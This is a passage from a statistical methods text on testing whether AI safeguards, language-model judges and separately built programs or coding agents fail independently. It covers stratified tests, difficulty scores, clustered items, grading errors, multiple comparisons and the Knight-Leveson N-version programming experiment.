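The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test adds up excesses and deficits across groups, so it can miss dependence that changes direction between them. If the safeguards had jointly missed only 14 of the code requests, with the same miss rates, the deficit of 18 for code would cancel the excess of 18 for prose and the statistic would be zero.

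The Breslow-Day test looks for such differences. Its null hypothesis is that the odds ratio is the same in every group. Norman Breslow and Nicholas Day were statisticians who set out how to combine two-by-two tables in *Classical Methods of Analysis of Grouped Data*. The calculation, which an R function called *The Breslow-Day test of homogeneity of odds ratios over strata* carries out, has four steps:

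1. Estimate a common odds ratio by adding up aₖdₖ/nₖ over the groups and dividing by the sum of bₖcₖ/nₖ.
2. For each group, find the number of joint failures, eₖ, that would produce this odds ratio with the group's totals unchanged. This means solving a quadratic equation and keeping the root that leaves no cell negative.
3. Calculate each group's variance, vₖ, by adding the reciprocals of the four expected counts and taking the reciprocal of that sum.
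4. Add up (aₖ − eₖ)²/vₖ over the groups and compare the total with the chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of groups.

If there are 50 joint misses for prose and 14 for code, the common odds ratio is exactly 1 and the expected count is 32 in each group. Both observed counts differ from 32 by 18, and each variance is 17.3, so each group contributes 18²/17.3, or 18.75, to the Breslow-Day statistic. The total is 37.5, which is strong evidence that the odds ratios differ. With 50 joint misses in both groups, as in the table, the odds ratios are equal and the statistic is zero.

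Many programs apply Tarone's correction to the Breslow-Day statistic, subtracting a small amount so that its distribution is closer to chi-square. According to the R documentation for *BreslowDayTest*, the test needs a fairly large sample in each group and at least 80% of expected counts above five. The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test needs only the overall sample to be large.

The Breslow-Day p-value can be unreliable when failures are rare, even if the expected counts meet the 80% rule. In the example with five joint failures among the easy items, seven of the eight expected counts are above five. The statistic is about 104, but nearly all of that comes from the remaining cell, whose expected count is 0.23. Exact tests within each group are safer in this case.

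### Where the difficulty score comes from

An evaluator can sometimes group items without looking at failures. Bishop and colleagues classify the demands on a reactor's protection system into fewer than 20 types, according to the equipment needed to respond. They consider it plausible that hardware is equally likely to fail on every demand of one type, but less plausible that software is.

AI evaluations rarely have such a natural classification, so evaluators often score each item's difficulty by how many other systems fail it. The score has to exclude both systems in the pair being tested, because including them biases their measured association downward. For example, among items that exactly five of ten systems fail, four of the other nine systems fail an item if the first system fails it, compared with five if the first system passes.

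Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, use a score of this kind to test pairs of language models without dividing the items into groups. For each pair among 18 models, they take the share of the other 16 that fail an item as its difficulty, t. They then fit a logistic curve for each model in the pair:

probability of failure = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βt)),

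where α and β are numbers estimated from that model's results. Multiplying the two models' fitted probabilities gives the chance of a joint failure on each item under conditional independence. They get a p-value by simulating independent outcomes with these probabilities. Their index of dependence gives more weight to joint failures on easy items, where a few surprising ones might otherwise go unnoticed.

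Another approach is ordinary logistic regression, which predicts the second system's failure from the first system's failure and the difficulty score. Fidler and Nagelkerke (2013), in *The Mantel-Haenszel procedure revisited*, point out that this method, unlike the Mantel-Haenszel method, does not treat the two variables symmetrically. Swapping the systems can therefore change the regression's adjusted odds ratio.

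### Noisy scores leave false dependence behind

All of these methods adjust for the measured score, which is only an estimate of difficulty. If a score puts a fifth of the easy items in the hard group and a fifth of the hard items in the easy group, each group contains both easy and hard items, so Eckhardt and Lee's result applies again within each group.

In the first example, 64% of the original covariance remains after adjustment with this score. With 1,000 items, the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel statistic would be about 16, and an evaluator would report dependence "after controlling for difficulty" between two systems that fail independently on every item. Adding items makes this worse, because the statistic grows in proportion to the number of items while the errors in the score stay the same.

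The score becomes more accurate with more outside systems. Suppose the outside systems have the same failure rates as the pair, 2% on easy items and 38% on hard ones, and, like the pair, fail independently on each item. With three outside systems, grouping items by the number of outside failures would leave 48% of the covariance between the pair's failures. With ten it would leave 12%, and with 16 it would leave 4%. Even 12% would be enough to reject conditional independence in most evaluations with 10,000 items.

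These figures are probably optimistic for real models. Outside systems from the same few families tend to repeat each other's failures, so ten of them provide less information than ten independent ones. Difficulty also has more than one dimension. Two items may have the same failure rate among outside models, one because it requires arithmetic and the other because it requires knowledge of chemistry. If both systems in the pair are weak at chemistry, their failures will coincide among items with the same failure rate. Similarly, Littlewood and colleagues expect dependence to remain within classes of inputs because a restricted class tends to pose similar problems to both development teams.

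### Scores that absorb a shared defect

A difficulty score can also remove dependence that an evaluator wants to find. Suppose two systems share a defect that makes both fail the same 5% of items, and each independently fails 10% of the rest. Each then has a failure rate of 14.5%, and they fail together on about 6% of items, compared with 2.1% under independence, which gives a φ of 0.31.

If the outside systems lack the defect, the affected items look no harder than the others, and the stratified test still finds far more joint failures than expected. If all the outside systems share the defect, they all fail the affected items, which then look like the hardest in the evaluation. Once these items have their own group, both tested systems fail everything in it, so the group has zero variance and contributes nothing to the test. The two systems then appear conditionally independent, although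 their outcomes have not changed.

Failure counts alone don't show whether an item is inherently hard or exposes a defect that all the systems share. Eckhardt and Lee's model doesn't separate the two, because a misunderstanding that most programmers share counts as difficulty. Littlewood and colleagues also note that an input's difficulty depends on how developers build the programs. A difficulty score based on current language models measures what is hard for those models, including the effects of any training data they share.

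The right outside systems therefore depend on the purpose of the test. To find out whether two models share a defect because they come from the same developer, an evaluator can reasonably score difficulty with models from other developers. To look for a weakness common to all language models, the evaluator needs a measure that doesn't come from language models, such as human error rates. Reporting the result under several scores at least shows how much it depends on this choice. For the judges in Yang's study, the share of dependence attributed to difficulty ranged from 31.8% to 61.8%, depending on the score and on what counted as a miss.

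### Random-intercept and item-response models

Statistical models can estimate difficulty and the systems' failure rates together, which avoids treating a noisy score as exact. A random-intercept model assumes that

log-odds that system j fails item i = αⱼ + uᵢ,

where αⱼ describes how prone the system is to fail and uᵢ is the item's difficulty. The model treats the difficulties as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and estimates their spread, σ. Given uᵢ, it assumes that all the systems fail independently. It therefore predicts how often each pair should fail together because of difficulty alone, and any excess suggests something specific to that pair. Alotaibi and Ahmed fit a model of this type to repeated tests of several safeguards and report the predicted association alongside the excess.

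Two systems tested once on each item are not enough to detect dependence beyond what shared difficulty explains. Their four counts add up to n, so only three can vary freely, and the model has three parameters, α₁, α₂ and σ. With a large enough σ, it can fit any table with positive dependence exactly, which leaves no excess to detect. A third system helps because a single σ must then account for the overlap in three pairs. If one pair overlaps much more than the other two, the model will fit poorly.

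Item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams, adds a number for how strongly each system responds to difficulty:

log-odds that system j fails item i = λⱼ(uᵢ − sⱼ),

where sⱼ is the system's ability and λⱼ its sensitivity to difficulty. This suits systems whose failure rates rise at different speeds as items get harder. The extra flexibility also makes pair dependence harder to find, because the model can explain an overlap by giving both systems a high λ. With only three systems, three values of λ can usually account for the overlaps in all three pairs, so the evaluator needs more systems.

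These models cannot separate difficulty from a defect that every system shares, since both raise the joint failures of all pairs and increase σ. They also rely on assumptions about the distribution of difficulty and the shape of the failure curves. If an assumption is wrong, some pairs can appear to have excess joint failures, so it is worth checking whether the same pairs stand out in a simple stratified test.

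### Selecting items by their failures

Adjusting for difficulty cannot correct every distortion caused by item selection. Suppose two systems independently fail 20% of 1,000 items, giving a = 40, b = 160, c = 160 and d = 640. If an evaluator keeps only the 360 items that at least one system fails, d becomes zero. The expected number of joint failures rises to 200 × 200/360, or about 111, but the observed number is still 40. φ falls from 0 to −0.80, and the systems appear to complement each other extremely well. If the evaluator keeps only the items on which the systems disagree, φ is −1 regardless of the original data.

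Selecting items by one system's outcomes distorts the results less. Suppose an evaluator keeps every item that the first system fails and a random quarter of those it passes, perhaps because grading the second system's answers is expensive. On average this divides both c and d by four, so the odds ratio ad/bc stays the same, at 2.95 in the pooled table from the first example. However, the second system's failure rate in the sample rises from 20% to 26%, and φ rises from 0.20 to 0.23. To recover the original failure rates and φ, the evaluator has to multiply the sampled c and d by four.

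Medical researchers rely on the same property of the odds ratio when they compare people with and without a disease. Mantel and Haenszel warn that an inappropriate comparison group can produce misleading associations. In a paired evaluation, the evaluator must not use the second system's results to choose among the items that the first system passes. If the evaluator takes these from "known easy" items that the second system passes, c is zero and the odds ratio is infinite, even for independent systems. Keeping only the items that the first system fails makes both c and d zero, so neither the odds ratio nor φ can be calculated.

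Developers also make benchmarks harder by keeping only items that an earlier model failed. If that model has the same failure rates as the pair in the first example, 95% of the remaining items are hard. The pair's failure rates rise from 20% to 36%, even though the systems haven't changed. Their failures also look almost independent, with φ falling from 0.20 to 0.03, because the remaining items vary much less in difficulty.

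Repairing a system after seeing its failures has a related effect. For one of the collections that Yang used, the developers added a rule whenever a case exposed a gap in the rule layer, then kept the case in the test. These repairs move items from a to c and from b to d. If developers repaired a random half of the first system's failures in the pooled table, the odds ratio would fall from 2.95 to 2.52. The repaired system may also do better on these cases than on new ones, so testing it on new items would give a more reliable estimate of its miss rate and its overlap with the other gates.

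## Repeated items, grading errors and many pairs

The tests described so far assume that items are drawn independently. Many evaluations break this assumption by including several paraphrases of one prompt, translations of one question or questions about one passage.

Suppose two systems each fail 100 of 200 items and fail together on 55, compared with 50 expected under independence. Then φ = 0.1 and Pearson's statistic, nφ², is 2, with a p-value of 0.16. If the evaluator replaces each item with five paraphrases, and each system's outcome on all five matches its outcome on the original, all four counts in the two-by-two table are multiplied by five. φ is still 0.1, but the statistic rises to 10 and the p-value falls to 0.002, even though the paraphrases add no information about the overlap.

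The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert called this kind of mistake pseudoreplication, a term that *GYROval* (2026) applies to evaluations of language models. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, avoids it by treating 30 questions, each with six paraphrases, as 30 independent units rather than 180.

### The design effect

The design effect is the factor by which similarity within groups of items inflates a variance. For a test of association, it can be derived from the product Z = (X₁ − p₁)(X₂ − p₂) for each item, where X₁ and X₂ are 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The sum of Z over all items is a − np₁p₂, the excess of joint failures. If the systems are independent, Z has mean zero and variance v₁v₂, where v₁ = p₁(1 − p₁) and v₂ = p₂(1 − p₂). If the items are also independent of each other, the sum has variance nv₁v₂, and Pearson's statistic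 is the squared excess divided by this variance.

Now suppose the items come in groups of m. Let ρ₁ be the correlation between the first system's outcomes on two items from the same group, and ρ₂ the same for the second system. If the systems are independent of each other, the covariance between the two items' values of Z is ρ₁v₁ × ρ₂v₂. Each item has m − 1 others in its group, so the variance of a group's total is

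m · v₁v₂ · [1 + (m − 1)ρ₁ρ₂].

The part in square brackets is the design effect. In the example, both correlations are 1 and m = 5, so the design effect is 5, and dividing the inflated statistic of 10 by 5 gives back 2. *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2015) gives the same formula for regression, with the correlations of the predictor and the error in place of ρ₁ and ρ₂. For groups of unequal size, m − 1 becomes the mean size minus 1, plus the variance of the sizes divided by the mean size.

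If the systems are independent and the design effect is 5, an uncorrected test at the 5% level rejects independence about 38% of the time. If both correlations are 0.5, the design effect is 2 and the test rejects 17% of the time. If either correlation is zero, the test needs no correction.

A single system's failure rate has a different design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which the statistician Leslie Kish defined for surveys. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that allowing for groups multiplied the standard error of Anthropic models' scores by 1.10 on RACE-H, 1.88 on MGSM and 3.05 on DROP. MGSM has 250 questions, each in ten languages, so its design effect of 1.88², or about 3.5, implies a within-group correlation of about 0.28. If a second system had the same correlation, the design effect for their association would be 1 + 9 × 0.28², or about 1.7, compared with 3.5 for either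 failure rate.

Even a weak correlation matters in large groups. Cameron and Miller describe a wage regression by Brent Moulton in which the errors for people in the same state had a correlation of only 0.032. With 387 people per state and a predictor that was constant within each state, the design effect was 13.3. A safeguard that blocks or allows whole topics would create the same problem in a paired evaluation, because its outcomes would be constant within each topic.

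### Estimating the correction from the data

In *On Chi-Squared Tests for Multiway Contingency Tables* (1984), Rao and Scott derived corrections of this type for survey data. The simplest version divides Pearson's statistic by an estimated design effect (*Hypotheses Testing from Complex Survey Data Using Bootstrap Weights*, 2019).

An evaluator can also avoid estimating ρ₁ and ρ₂ by adding up Z within each group to get a group total S, then calculating

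(sum of S)² / (sum of S²).

This is the method Miller recommends for scores, applied to the products Z. With five identical paraphrases per item, every S is five times the original item's Z, so the fives cancel and the statistic is 2.

The method needs many groups. Cameron and Miller warn that tests reject too often when there are few groups, which can mean fewer than 20 or fewer than 50 depending on the data. *GYROval* gives a false positive rate of 8% to 12% for a nominal 5% test with 11 to 20 groups. *Position* (2025) advises against relying on the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred items, and finds that intervals based on it can fail for grouped questions even after the standard adjustment. When failures are rare, even a thousand groups may be too few if only a handful contain joint failures.

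### Shuffling and resampling whole groups

The evaluator should shuffle the second system's 1,000 outcomes in blocks, keeping each set of five identical outcomes together. The p-value is then about 0.20, the same as Fisher's exact test gives for the 200 original items. Shuffling the outcomes one by one would scatter each set across unrelated items and give a p-value of about 0.002 again. The evaluator can swap only blocks of the same size, and *Nonparametric Analysis of Clustered Multivariate Data* (2018) cautions that this may leave few possible rearrangements.

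Shuffling within groups, as in the stratified version of Fisher's test, instead tests whether failures coincide among the items of one group. In this example, it would leave the data unchanged because all five outcomes in a group are identical.

To get a confidence interval, the evaluator draws whole groups at random with replacement, keeps both systems' outcomes on every item in them, and recalculates φ or the odds ratio for each resample. Kaplan resamples whole questions 10,000 times, and *evalci* has a function for this. The method becomes unreliable when a few groups contain most of the joint failures. If 15 joint failures come from three of 200 groups, about 5% of the resamples contain no joint failures.

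Comparisons of failure rates need a similar adjustment. Valerie Durkalski and colleagues proposed a version of McNemar's test for grouped pairs, which *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* uses to compare patients' answers with those of relatives. If group k has nₖ items, of which only the first system fails bₖ and only the second fails cₖ, the statistic is

[Σ(bₖ − cₖ)/nₖ]² / Σ[(bₖ − cₖ)/nₖ]².

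With identical paraphrases, this equals McNemar's statistic for the original items, whereas the ordinary formula gives a value five times as large. Gopstein's (2018) R package, *Statistical Methods for Analyzing Clustered Matched Pair Data*, includes this version and three others. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* uses one of them, by Nancy Obuchowski, grouping cases by the pair of readers who read them. Like McNemar's test, all four compare only failure rates.

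### Repeated runs are not new items

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so evaluators may run each item several times. Miller warns against pooling these answers as though each came from a new question. If the evaluator runs each of n items K times and averages the results, the variance of a system's score is

(variance of the items' failure probabilities + average variance between runs / K) / n.

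More runs reduce only the second term. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first term data noise and the second prediction noise, and finds that prediction noise is usually larger when comparing two models on the same questions. Repeated runs can therefore make such a comparison much more precise, but they cannot show how the models would do on other questions.

The same is true of joint failures. For each item, the evaluator can multiply the share of runs that the first system fails by the share that the second fails, then average the products over the items. The two systems discussed earlier, which fail easy items with probability 2% and hard ones with probability 38%, have a joint failure rate of 7.2%. With 1,000 items and one run of each system, the standard error of the estimate is 0.82 percentage points. Running each system five times per item reduces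 this to 0.36 points, but no number of runs can reduce it below 0.23, because that much error comes from the choice of items. If each system always gave the same answer to a given item, extra runs would not help.

A two-by-two table of a single item's runs is also the wrong way to look for dependence. Separate runs have no natural pairing, so the first system's third run is no more related to the second system's third run than to its fourth. Such a table should show independence even when both systems tend to fail on the same items. Paired runs that share something random, such as the same simulated user, are an exception.

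Some evaluators reduce the runs to one outcome by majority vote, but Wang points out that this changes the average score. A system that fails an item with probability 38% fails a majority of five runs only 28% of the time. The measured overlap is therefore between two systems that each answer five times and vote, which is useful only if the deployed systems will do the same.

### Grading errors made separately for each system

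Even when items are independent, the recorded failures may differ from the real ones. Evaluators often use a language model as a judge, and these judges mark some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most existing pipelines either treat the judge's output as correct or apply rough fixes without modelling its errors.

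Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the share of real failures that it records as failures, and t its specificity, the share of real passes that it records as passes. A real failure raises the chance of a recorded one from 1 − t to s, a difference of s + t − 1. If the judge makes its errors separately for each system, and at the same rates on every item, then

recorded covariance = (s + t − 1)² × real covariance.

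If the real failures are independent, the recorded ones are too, but if they are dependent, grading errors weaken the recorded association. Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful items, with φ = 0.3 between their failures. If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the recorded miss rates are 13.5% and the recorded φ is 0.17. A test would need about three times as many items to reach the same chi-square statistic as it would without grading errors.

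The loss is greater when misses are rare, because most recorded misses are then grading errors. With miss rates of 1% and the same judge, φ falls from 0.3 to 0.04.

An evaluator who knows s and t can reverse the calculation. The real failure rate is (recorded rate + t − 1)/(s + t − 1), and the real covariance is the recorded covariance divided by (s + t − 1)². *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses sensitivity and specificity to correct a single system's score and provides a confidence interval. When failures are rare, a small error in the assumed specificity can change the corrected values a lot, so the evaluator needs a large sample of human-graded passes to estimate specificity.

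### Errors shared by both systems

Errors that affect both systems on the same items can create an association between independent failures. Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful items independently. But 5% of the items labelled harmful are in fact harmless, and both safeguards rightly let them through. In 1,000 items, the evaluation then records the following:

| | Harmful items | Mislabelled harmless items | All items |
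|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Recorded misses by each safeguard | 95 | 50 | 145 |
| Recorded joint misses | 9.5 | 50 | 59.5 |
| Joint misses expected under independence | 9.5 | 50 | 21 |

The recorded φ is 0.31, and Pearson's statistic is about 96. The failure rates and φ are the same as for the two systems discussed earlier that shared a real defect on 5% of items, so no test based on the four counts can distinguish a shared defect from a labelling error.

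Label errors distort the results more when the safeguards are better. If each safeguard misses only 2% of harmful items, wrong labels on just 1% of items produce a φ of 0.33 and almost 12 times as many joint misses as expected from the recorded miss rates if failures were independent. A wrong answer key has the same effect on a benchmark when two models both answer correctly and are marked wrong.

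Using one judge for both systems can also create shared errors, for instance if the judge misreads a certain kind of question. Kaplan argues that a judge's fixed biases cancel when comparing a model before and after a change. That holds for a difference in failure rates, but an item wrongly recorded as a failure for both systems adds to a, so these errors cancel in McNemar's test but accumulate in a test of association. Kaplan's judge gave the same label to 98.5% of replies when it scored them again, but this doesn't rule out shared errors, because a judge that repeats its mistakes would also be consistent.

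Evaluators can address this problem by having people check the joint failures. In the example, the evaluator would need to read only about 60 items to find all 50 wrong labels. Checking a random sample of the other items also helps, because correcting errors only where both systems failed can make the remaining overlap look too small.

The choice of judge adds uncertainty that ordinary standard errors leave out. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in applications to safety and political ideology, compared with ones that accounted for different judges and prompts. Adding items doesn't remove this uncertainty if one judge with one prompt grades them all. An evaluator can at least repeat the grading with another judge and a reworded prompt, then report how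 much φ changes.

### Testing every pair

With k systems there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so nine systems give 36 tests and 18 give 153. If nine systems all fail independently, testing every pair at the 5% level produces 1.8 false positives on average, and at least one about 84% of the time.

The tests are also related, because each system appears in k − 1 of them. Suppose system A is independent of both B and C. The correlation between A's excess joint failures with B and its excess joint failures with C then equals φ between B and C. If B and C are nearly identical, a chance overlap between A and B will almost certainly appear between A and C too, and an evaluator might mistake the second result for confirmation of the first.

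Holm's correction limits the probability of making even one false claim. The evaluator sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/M, the second with 0.05/(M − 1) and so on, and rejects independence for each pair until a p-value exceeds its cut-off. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false claims among all claims. The evaluator compares the p-value at rank i with 0.05 × i/M, finds the last one at or below its cut-off, and rejects independence for that pair and every pair ranked before it.

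The table below shows both applied to invented results for the ten pairs among five systems. It omits four p-values, all above 0.20.

| Rank | p-value | Holm cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |

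Holm's correction finds two dependent pairs and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure finds five. Holm's correction has at most a 5% chance of producing any false claim, however the tests are related, so it supports the claim that both of its pairs are dependent. An evaluator needs this stronger support to tell a developer not to combine two particular safeguards. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure supports only the weaker claim that most of its five pairs are probably dependent, which is enough for choosing pairs to investigate further. Its usual guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a certain way.

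The correction has to cover every test performed, including those the evaluator doesn't report. *evalci* compares the accuracy of nine models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, and applies Holm's correction across all 36 pairs. After correction, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* uses the same correction for pairwise McNemar tests among five language models.

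When failures are rare, such corrections make dependence harder to detect. In the earlier example where two safeguards each miss five of 50 items, three joint misses give a Fisher p-value of 0.005. With 36 pairs, Holm's first cut-off is 0.0014, so the two safeguards would need four joint misses to meet it. An evaluator who gets p-values by shuffling would also need at least 719 shuffles per pair, since the smallest possible p-value from N shuffles is 1/(N + 1).

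When an evaluator tests many pairs and picks the one with the least overlap, that low overlap is probably partly luck and is likely to be larger on new items. Retesting the chosen pair on new items removes this bias. Kaplan reports a similar effect for a trait selected because it had shifted strongly in a preliminary run. The shift was about 18 percentage points at first and 12 on newly written questions, although the first estimate was very uncertain.

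### Pairwise independence is not enough for three systems

Suppose an evaluator runs three safeguards on 10,000 harmful items:

| Safeguards that miss the item | Items |
|---|---|
| All three | 100 |
| Exactly two | 0 |
| Only the first | 900 |
| Only the second | 900 |
| Only the third | 900 |
| None | 7,200 |

Each safeguard misses 1,000 items, or 10%. Any two of them jointly miss 100, the number expected under independence, so φ and Pearson's statistic are zero for all three pairs. But 100 items get past all three safeguards, while multiplying the three miss rates gives an expected count of only 10.

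Three systems fail independently only if the joint failure rate equals the product of the separate failure rates for each of the three pairs and for all three systems together. For ten systems there are 1,013 such conditions, and only 45 of them concern pairs.

An evaluator can test the triple with the methods for pairs by treating "the first two both miss" as a single outcome. In the example, the third safeguard misses all 100 items that the first two both miss, but only 900 of the other 9,900. Pearson's statistic for this table is 909. The test is hard to use in practice because joint failures of three systems are usually very rare. If the safeguards are independent, the expected number of joint failures is one per thousand items when each misses 10%, and one per million when each misses 1%.

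The gap between pairwise and joint independence grows with the number of systems. Dung and Mai's figure of one in ten billion, for ten protections that each fail with probability 0.1, assumes joint independence. If the evaluator knows only that every pair is independent, the probability that all ten fail could be as high as 1%. This happens if all ten fail together 1% of the time, each fails alone 9% of the time, and no other combination of failures occurs.

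## Controlled experiments with separately built programs and agents

An evaluator with many systems can test for dependence among all of them at once instead of testing every pair. Knight and Leveson did this with 27 programs in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They were checking whether separately written programs fail independently, as advocates of N-version programming expected. In N-version programming, engineers run several programs written to one specification and accept the majority's output.

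### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote one program alone. They worked from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data, checks 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The tests were different for each program so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them.

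Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on one million random inputs. For each input, a program had to produce 241 true-or-false results. It failed if it crashed or if any result differed from that of a reference program. The worst program failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. Six programs never failed. They would have had to share any mistakes the reference program made, so grading errors are an unlikely explanation for any overlap in failures.

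### The null model and the result

If the programs fail independently, with failure rates p₁ to p₂₇, the probability that none of them fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

To get P₁, the probability that exactly one fails, we add up each program's probability of failing while the other 26 succeed. Two or more therefore fail with probability P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. Let K be the number of inputs, out of n, on which this happens. Knight and Leveson measured how many standard deviations K lies from its expected value:

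z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)).

K was 1,255. The expected number was 127, according to a recalculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a software engineering blog post. The published z is 100.51, and the threshold for significance at the 1% level is 2.33. The normal approximation can be poor when failures are rare, but as Shape of Code points out, the gap here is far too large for that to matter.

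K understates the overlap between pairs. Two inputs each caused eight programs to fail, and each of these inputs adds only one to K although it is a joint failure for 28 pairs. When joint failures are counted separately for each pair, the published figures give a total of 4,550 across 351 pairs, about 36 times the number expected under independence.

A single statistic for all the programs also doesn't show which pairs are dependent. Program 8 failed on 323 inputs, and program 20 failed on every one of them, compared with 0.3 joint failures expected under independence. Their φ is 0.59, the maximum possible for their failure rates. Programs 6 and 22 failed together 15 times, compared with 11 expected, a difference chance could easily produce (one-sided p ≈ 0.15). Program 24 failed 260 times and never on the same input as any of the Virginia programs, but only about one joint failure would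 be expected under independence, so this is little evidence of independence.

### What rejecting independence shows

The result is strong evidence that, on inputs generated this way, these programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the result would extend to other applications.

Voting still helped in this experiment. From the published counts, we can calculate how often at least two of three programs fail on the same input, averaged over every possible group of three. This happens on about 37 inputs per million, whereas a single program fails on 702 on average, so voting reduces failures by a factor of 19. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have left about one failure per million inputs. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have greatly underestimated the failure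 rate.

The test also does not identify the cause of the dependence. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, an explanation that Eckhardt and Lee's model formalises. Alternatively, debugging may remove unusual mistakes more easily than common ones, leaving mostly shared faults.

Programs can share a fault and still rarely fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results when precision is limited. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but it made two or more of them fail on the same input only eight times.

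### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to develop N-version programming at UCLA, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticised the experiment in several papers. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* in 1990.

The critics said that their own experiment had given different results. Its six programs, each in a different language, had 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that this was a count of faults, whereas independence concerns failures, and that they could find no sign that the UCLA researchers had tested for independence. They seem to be right about this. The mistake with cosines shows that identical faults may rarely cause programs to fail together, and Knight and Leveson also found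 that faults in unrelated parts of two programs could make both fail on the same input.

Critics also argued that the students had worked casually and tested too little. Knight and Leveson answered that the 200 tests were only an entry check after the students' own testing, and that their programs failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments with published failure rates. Their best evidence was a NASA experiment that tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs. Its development method was close to the one the critics recommended, and its researchers, who included Kelly, also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent.

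Avizienis and Lyu argued that Knight and Leveson's six-page specification left little room for diversity, whereas the specification in their own study ran to 64 pages. Knight and Leveson replied that the longer document prescribed algorithms, which left programmers fewer choices. An experiment using two development methods on the same application would settle this, but nobody had run one.

Joseph's objection to the definition of failure is stronger. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if a majority of programs make similar errors, while Knight and Leveson counted any coincident failure. They replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. This is true of a missile defence system, but some systems can stop safely. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs and turned the signals red when the programs disagreed. For such a system, the evaluator should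 count only identical wrong outputs as joint failures in a.

### The same specification with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which wrote one program to the 1986 specification. Of these programs, 48 passed the entry check. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent (z = 29.2).

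Changing the programming language hardly reduced shared failures. Shape of Code counts 426 inputs on which two or more Pascal programs failed, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. Since there are only 429 such inputs across all the programs, at least 416 must have made two or more programs fail in every language.

Ron and colleagues trace many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Where it is ambiguous, a program can count as failing just because the reference program implements a different reading, so part of this overlap may be a shared grading error. Voting again helped, but less than in 1986. The average number of failures per million fell from 387 for one program to 131 for groups of three. If failures were independent, groups of three would average about 0.3.

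Ron and colleagues tested whether common origin matters by comparing pairs of programs from the same agent system with pairs from different ones. They found strong clusters of shared failures even across agent systems. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of solutions from the same model with pairs from different models, using twelve models and 224 programming problems. For each pair, they divided the excess of joint failures over the number expected under independence by its standard deviation, with each solution's total number of failures held fixed. The square of this ratio is Pearson's statistic multiplied by (n − 1)/n, the adjustment that Campbell proposed.

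Failures overlapped less between solutions from different models than between solutions from the same model, but still far more than expected under independence. Voting among five solutions achieved 44% of the reliability gain expected under independence, but less than 30% when one model wrote all five. Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation treats all tests as equally hard. They analysed ordinary tests and edge cases separately, but difficulty can still vary a lot within each category.

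### Assigning models to pairs of agents

In the experiment described in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, the researchers controlled how much two agents had in common. The agents carried out six types of retail and financial tasks, called "missions", such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. A program scored each agent's result against fixed rules, without using a language model as a judge.

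In the main experiment, the first agent handed its work to the second. The first agent always ran mistral-small-24b, while the second ran the same model, a smaller model from the same vendor, or a model from another vendor. Each of these three arms had 6,000 missions. The researchers added one half to every cell before calculating odds ratios. The table shows odds ratios converted from the published logarithms, except in the last row, which is calculated from the counts.

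| | Same model | Same vendor | Different vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second agent | mistral-small-24b | ministral-8b | gemma-3-12b-it |
| Both fail (a) | 2,177 | 2,289 | 1,987 |
| Only the first fails (b) | 189 | 66 | 289 |
| Only the second fails (c) | 52 | 757 | 225 |
| Neither fails (d) | 3,582 | 2,888 | 3,499 |
| Failure rates | 39.4% and 37.2% | 39.3% and 50.8% | 37.9% and 36.9% |
| Joint failure rate | 36.3% | 38.2% | 33.1% |
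| Expected under independence | 14.6% | 19.9% | 14.0% |
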